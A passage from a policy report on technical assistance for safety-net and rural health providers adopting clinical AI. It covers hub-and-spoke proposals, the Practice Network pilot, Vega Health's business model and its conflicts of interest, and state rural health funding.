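Hubs would help a spoke choose a product, deal with the vendor, test the product locally, assess its risks and monitor it. They would also advise on law, ethics and regulation. A hub could specialize in one service, one use of AI or one type of provider, such as rural hospitals, and several hubs could work with the same spoke.

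A coordinating center would find out what each spoke needs, bring together the right hubs, check whether their help is working, and share lessons across the network. The authors want objective measures for deciding which organizations are good enough to be hubs, and regular reassessment of those chosen. A spoke that built up enough expertise could become a hub itself, though the steps for this haven't been worked out.

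Their example is a community hospital that wants a sepsis prediction tool. The coordinating center would connect it with health systems that have used one, whether or not they belong to a university, and with other hubs as needed. One hub might help compare products, another might run the chosen tool on the hospital's data, and a third might review the contract. A health system like MetroHealth could explain how it brought pharmacists into the response. The community hospital's own staff would still have to work out who can act on an alert overnight.

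Federal or state agencies would set up and fund the coordinating centers, much as ONC and HRSA did before. Hubs would need initial and continuing funding, which could depend on the services they offer. Insurers could contribute, philanthropies could pay for early trials, and spokes might buy specialized services under separate contracts. They might also need long-term public money for the AI tools and computer systems. Gulamali and colleagues do not estimate the total cost, but they count about 1,500 community health centers that the network might have to consider, in addition to the country's hospitals.

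The plan also leaves a conflict of interest unresolved. AI vendors could serve as hubs while selling products to the spokes, and a consulting firm could recommend further services it sells. Companies such as Sendak's own Vega Health would seem to qualify as hubs. Reassessing the quality of hubs would help only if it also covered the independence of their advice.

### How far the comparison holds

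The regional centers are a good precedent for how an AI network could reach under-resourced providers. Within about three years of the first grants, they were working with most federally qualified health centers and critical access hospitals. They did this partly by employing people local doctors already trusted, and many set up groups where practices using the same software could learn from one another.

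The federal programs are a weaker guide to what the help should achieve. ONC could count the doctors who had a working EHR and pay the centers accordingly, because it wanted nearly every practice to have one. But an AI tool may not be worth adopting, and if the government paid hubs for each installation, they would profit from recommending tools that a hospital would be better off without.

Gulamali and colleagues want evaluators to judge AI programs on safe and effective use rather than adoption rates alone, and they expect good programs to end spending on tools that bring no benefit. By that standard, a hub that talked a hospital out of a bad purchase would have succeeded. Yet they also recommend financial incentives for adopting AI, which could encourage hospitals to make such purchases. It would be safer to pay for a completed local test, whether or not the hospital then adopted the tool.

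HITECH also came with a checklist of what an EHR should do and how doctors should use it. Even so, certified products caused the centers serious trouble. AI tools range from sepsis alerts to scribes, so no single list could cover them. Hubs would therefore have to use much more judgment than the EHR advisers did.

Providers also need help with AI tools for longer than they did with EHRs. Installing an EHR was a project with an end, even though the system then required upkeep. A provider may add new AI tools every year while still monitoring the old ones. A four-year grant could get a tool running but end while the clinic still lacked the staff to monitor it. The authors propose ongoing public funding, along with training that gradually turns spokes into hubs. That may work for a mid-sized community hospital, but a critical access hospital with one or two IT staff may need outside help for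 as long as it uses AI.

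## What has been tried since 2024

Six months after the Senate hearing, the Health AI Partnership began giving a few providers the kind of help Sendak had asked Congress to fund. Gulamali and colleagues describe the program, called the Practice Network, as a demonstration project funded by philanthropy. It ran from August 2024 to August 2025 and supported four federally qualified health centers and one community hospital. Each picked one AI tool to work on, according to *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net*, a presentation by two of the program's leaders (Balu and Hasan, 2025).

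| Organization | Location | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| North Country HealthCare | Northern Arizona | AI scribe |
| Health Center of Southeast Texas | Cleveland, Texas | AI scribe |
| San Ysidro Health | San Diego County, California | Device that screens for diabetic eye disease |
| Community-University Health Care Center | Minneapolis, Minnesota | Epic model that predicts missed appointments |
| WakeMed | Raleigh, North Carolina | Second version of Epic's sepsis model |

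Of the tools in the pilot, only the eye-screening device and the sepsis model are the kind Sendak wants tested at every new site, so the pilot included some easier cases.

### What the five sites received

Participation was free. Each site had a mentor, a project plan built around the Partnership's eight decision points, and access to a shared library of templates. Specialists held office hours to answer questions about regulation, product testing, liability, vendor contracts and working with patients' communities. The advisers included staff from the Mayo Clinic and the law firm DLA Piper. Some sessions covered Epic's free software for evaluating models and the support Epic offers for its AI tools. These sessions were useful to the two sites installing Epic products, but they also meant that some of the advice concerned the vendor's own services.

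Duke could also share lessons from its own mistakes. Its team had built a model to predict sepsis in children. The model did well on past records and should have produced about two alarms a day. In a two-month silent trial, it produced 30 a day and flagged almost every child in the emergency department within an hour of arrival. The team found that the model had relied on information that gave away the answer in the old records. A community hospital running the same trial would have noticed the excess alarms, but without data scientists it would have struggled to find the cause.

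The sites had trouble judging products even when the vendor helped, according to Healthcare IT News' *5 under-resourced health centers tackle AI’s challenges together* (2025). They also had little experience negotiating with AI companies and could end up with unfavorable contracts. Sendak said the sites often wanted advice on how to respond to a vendor's terms, and that the office hours had been especially useful.

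At North Country, which cares for 55,000 people at 13 clinics, doctors were already using free AI products on their own. Jennifer Cortes, a physician there, wanted to replace these with something safer. Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* (2025) describes the problems the clinics faced before they tested any tool. They had internet problems almost daily. The company behind their EHR was ending support for their version, so they had to plan a year-long move to a new one. The chief information officer and the compliance director left. When Cortes and her colleagues started writing rules for AI, they found that their general rules for handling data were inadequate and had to work on those too.

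North Country's leaders were reluctant to join because the scribe cost money, even though the help was free. Cortes expected to begin a pilot at one clinic in May 2025, nine months into the 12-month program. "We're missing even the basics," she told Healthcare Dive. Mentors could review documents and provide some of the missing expertise, but they could not fix the Wi-Fi or pay for a new EHR.

Some advisers think providers can find more of the capacity in-house. Center for Care Innovations' *Navigating the AI Landscape for the Health Care Safety Net* summarizes a session that included advice to form AI groups from existing IT, legal, compliance and security staff, on the grounds that most organizations don't need a dedicated AI team. That may suit a large health center, but North Country had just lost two of the obvious candidates for such a group.

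### Results so far, and the number of providers left

Gulamali and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a rigorous independent evaluation was under way but its findings were not yet available. No outcome data appear to have come out since. The paper doesn't give the evaluation's design or how many of the five tools were in use when the program ended.

The available evidence is participants' praise, selected by the program's leaders. One participant said that the Partnership's resources had helped improve oversight of data and clinical software, and that "our team has more confidence too." Balu and Hasan's presentation also lists what the sites still needed, including ways to assess vendors, tell patients about AI and monitor tools after installation. The sites were chosen through a competitive application, so they were probably better organized or more motivated than most. An evaluation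 that counted only satisfied participants would be poor evidence of how a typical clinic would do.

The pilot was also tiny. Gulamali and colleagues count 1,500 community health centers and 6,200 hospitals in the country, and write that many of them urgently need help. The total of 7,700 is an upper limit on the number that need help, since it includes places like Duke. If about 40% of hospitals use predictive AI and test most of it for accuracy, as in the 2023 survey, about 3,700 hospitals do not. Adding every health center gives roughly 5,200 organizations, about a thousand times as many as the pilot served. This estimate is rough, because some of those hospitals use no predictive AI and may not want any, and others belong to systems that could help them.

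California is the most likely place for a larger version. The Partnership has been working with the California Health Care Foundation and The SCAN Foundation to develop an assistance program for the state's safety-net providers. It had a planning grant by spring 2025, and Sendak hoped that states would pay for such programs if the federal government did not. The program was still in development in October, and there is no sign yet that it has enrolled providers.

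### Vega Health

Sendak also started a company to address this need, Vega Health, which launched publicly in October 2025 with $4 million from Bessemer Venture Partners, a venture capital firm. Axios reported in *Durham startup wants to help health care systems navigate AI* that the company had seven full-time employees and enough money for about two years.

Sendak gave two reasons for founding Vega Health. The first was that Sepsis Watch, an alert system he had worked on at Duke, had reached only two health systems after about ten years, despite a multimillion-dollar federal grant to commercialize it. The second was that the Health AI Partnership, as a university-based nonprofit effort, could advise a hospital but could not supply the infrastructure or do the installation and analysis, he said in Fierce Healthcare's *Vega Health launches out of stealth*. He told his investors, Cowan and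 Co Ting Keh (2026), in *Meet the co-founder of Vega Health* that the Partnership "couldn't crack the last-mile implementation" because best practices and a community "weren't enough".

Sendak helped run the Partnership, and without an evaluation, his admission is some of the best evidence of where its help fell short. As a founder, he also has a commercial interest in making this point, because it explains why customers need his product.

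Vega installs its software at a health system and connects it to EHR data. It then runs AI models from its marketplace on the system's own patients, so the buyer can see how each one performs before paying. If the health system buys one, Vega helps fit it into staff routines and monitors its accuracy, whether staff use it and what happens to patients. Vega could take over much of the technical work that MetroHealth did itself, though the hospital would still have to decide who responds to an alert.

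Customers pay a subscription for Vega's platform and a separate fee for each tool, which Vega splits with the developer, according to GrepBeat's *Durham’s Vega Health Connects Healthcare Systems and AI Developers*. The marketplace opened with about a dozen models from Duke. In 2026 Vega added five from the Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation, a nonprofit spun out of a large safety-net health system in Dallas. By then Vega was working with two community health systems that include critical access hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Vega Health licenses AI models from Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation*. No larger customer count seems to have appeared since.

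Sendak's expectations of small providers also changed with the company. In 2024 he told Senator Cassidy that every organization needed to be able to govern AI locally. At Vega's launch he described an outside partner that would do the evaluations for small organizations so that each one "doesn't have to learn" how. He also said that a model's owner should monitor it, because most health systems lack the expertise. The testing still uses local data, but his position is now closer to Mello's view of what small rural facilities can manage.

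### Who can afford it

Vega is marketing first to mid-sized health systems. Sendak told his investors that most AI companies compete for about 400 hospitals tied to elite universities, and that Vega is building for the other 93%. Many of those hospitals can pay something. The two customers show that a critical access hospital can get Vega's help if it belongs to a system that buys it, but not that an independent one could afford it.

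Health centers are in a harder position, with an average net margin of 1.6% in 2023, down from 4.5% the year before, according to figures from the health policy organization KFF reported by Healthcare Dive. A health center that hesitates over the price of a scribe is unlikely to add a platform subscription. The products may not suit health centers either. All five Parkland models are for patients in hospital, emergency departments or urgent care, while the four health centers in the Practice Network wanted scribes, eye screening and help with missed appointments.

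Sendak now has a financial interest in the policy he recommends. A company like Vega could reach poorer providers if a state, an insurer or a foundation paid, and under the plan in the 2025 paper, public money could pay such companies to act as hubs. The paper came out on October 23, 2025, the same month Vega launched. It lists Sendak at Duke, and its main text does not mention the company. Steve Miff, who heads the Parkland center, is also one of its authors, and his organization now earns a share of what Vega's customers pay for its models. The company was not the reason for the argument, since the paper was already in peer review by the spring of 2025 and Sendak had asked the Senate for the same kind of network a year before that. But the financial ties are a reason to want independent evidence for the policy.

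Vega's own testing also involves a conflict of interest. Vega earns a subscription fee even when it recommends no purchase, but it earns more when a hospital buys, and a hospital without analysts can't easily check the test. The obvious alternative is often a tool from the hospital's EHR vendor, which Vega has no financial reason to favor. Sendak says the company will advise against a model that performs badly on a hospital's patients, and will tell customers when to stop paying for one. "We are not trying to be a kingmaker," he told Fierce Healthcare. A public program that paid firms like Vega could require them to publish their test results, or pay a different organization to run the tests.

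### Fifty billion dollars for rural health

The largest new source of public money is the Rural Health Transformation Program, which Congress created in 2025 and which has little to do with Sendak. It gives states a total of $10 billion a year from 2026 to 2030. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, divides half equally among participating states and allocates the rest according to need and other factors.

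CMS's *Transforming Rural Healthcare in America* lists ten permitted uses of funds, and each state must choose at least three. One is training and technical assistance for rural hospitals adopting new technology, including AI. Another combines technical assistance with software and hardware. A state can therefore pay for the help Sendak wants, but it can also spend on AI tools without providing that help.

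KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* reviewed states' plans in August 2026 and found a lot of interest in using AI for notes, billing and referrals. Some plans extend to clinical care. Mississippi wants algorithms to guide emergency medics' decisions on triage and treatment, and North Dakota mentions AI that detects early signs of chronic disease. Several states will also fund groups to help rural providers vet, select or monitor tools, with training and continuing support. This support is close to the hub-and-spoke network and may reach far more providers than the Practice Network did.

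How the money divides between help and tools is unknown. A CMS spokesperson told KFF Health News that the agency has no reporting requirements specific to AI, though it is working on a form for states to report their overall progress. State announcements often don't separate the two either:

- North Carolina set aside $20 million a year to help rural providers assess their digital needs and modernize, according to WFDD's *State announces programs to strengthen rural healthcare technology* (2026). Northwest AHEC's *Practice Support Update Blog* describes what appears to be the same fund as open to AI for clinical decisions, telehealth, EHR upgrades and cybersecurity, through competitive applications.
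- Maine's $200 million rural health proposal includes AI but gives few details of which kinds, as Bader (2026) reported in *Maine to explore the role of AI in rural healthcare*.

A competitive fund also favors providers with staff who can write applications. In September 2026, a new statewide collaboration in North Carolina received funding to help rural clinics and hospitals use AI tools, according to a UNC School of Medicine item in Rural Health Information Hub's *News by Topic*.

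All the regional extension centers together cost less than 1.5% as much as the new program, before adjusting for inflation, so states could afford a substantial assistance network. Whether they pay for one will depend partly on how they define success. KFF Health News found that many state applications mention tracking only how widely providers adopt AI. Vermont requires recipients of its grants for AI scribes to report how many clinicians and patients the scribes serve, but not how much time they save. Texas will require organizations to track cost savings. Connecticut plans to track how often AI monitoring devices give accurate alerts, which is the only one of these measures that would reveal much about whether a tool works as intended on local patients.

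The evidence behind the spending is thin. Researchers found only 26 peer-reviewed studies of AI in rural health care published between 2010 and April 2025, and few of them examined implementation or outcomes. Jordan Everson, a former federal health IT official now at Georgetown, told KFF Health News that rural organizations run a high risk of signing contracts they "come to regret". But a hospital and clinic in Valentine, Nebraska, surveyed its clinicians before and after they began using AI scribes, and its technology head says the results showed less burnout. Such a survey is a useful local check that a small provider can afford, but it would not work for a model that predicts sepsis.

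The program also leaves out much of the safety net because it is for rural care. A health center in Minneapolis or San Diego would need another source of help. The law that created the program is expected to cut Medicaid spending by more than $900 billion over a decade, and Medicaid provides almost half of North Country's revenue. A state could train such a clinic's staff to monitor an AI tool, and the clinic might then be unable to pay them.

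### Help through health centers' own networks

In August 2025 the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose assurance laboratories had drawn Republican opposition, announced a partnership with the National Association of Community Health Centers. The two groups planned to survey AI use, write guides to adopting and managing AI tools, offer an AI course for staff and leaders, and create a certification for vendors that want to sell to health centers. Healthcare Dive reported that they would also support research on how AI affects patients' health.

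The guides and the course may have the same limits as the Partnership's own free guides. A certification could at least spare each clinic from questioning every vendor itself. The certification would be more convincing if CHAI, whose members include technology companies, left the assessments to people with no stake in the sales.

The most promising part of the plan uses networks that health centers already have. Many centers share an EHR through a joint organization, and CHAI wants such organizations to act as hubs for testing and monitoring AI, according to Fierce Healthcare. Such a hub could install a tool once for many clinics and combine their data, which would help with small sample sizes. It would also still be there after a 12-month pilot ended, because it already runs the clinics' software.

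The announcement included no public budget for this work. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said he had discussed discounts on AI tools with member companies, but discounts would not pay anyone to test the tools. He also described a goal for adoption, saying CHAI was working with several networks to get them started with AI within six months. The health center association estimated that the 2025 law would cause centers to lose 35,000 employees and force 1,800 sites to close.

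The association has since partnered with eClinicalWorks, an EHR company whose products support 850 health centers, to run an annual national survey of technology and AI adoption. Healthcare Innovation's *NACHC, eClinicalWorks Partner to Advance AI at Community Health Centers* reports that the survey will also cover implementation difficulties and emerging needs. It could provide the first regular national figures on adoption at these clinics, but it would be useful for planning assistance only if it also covered whether clinics test and monitor their tools.
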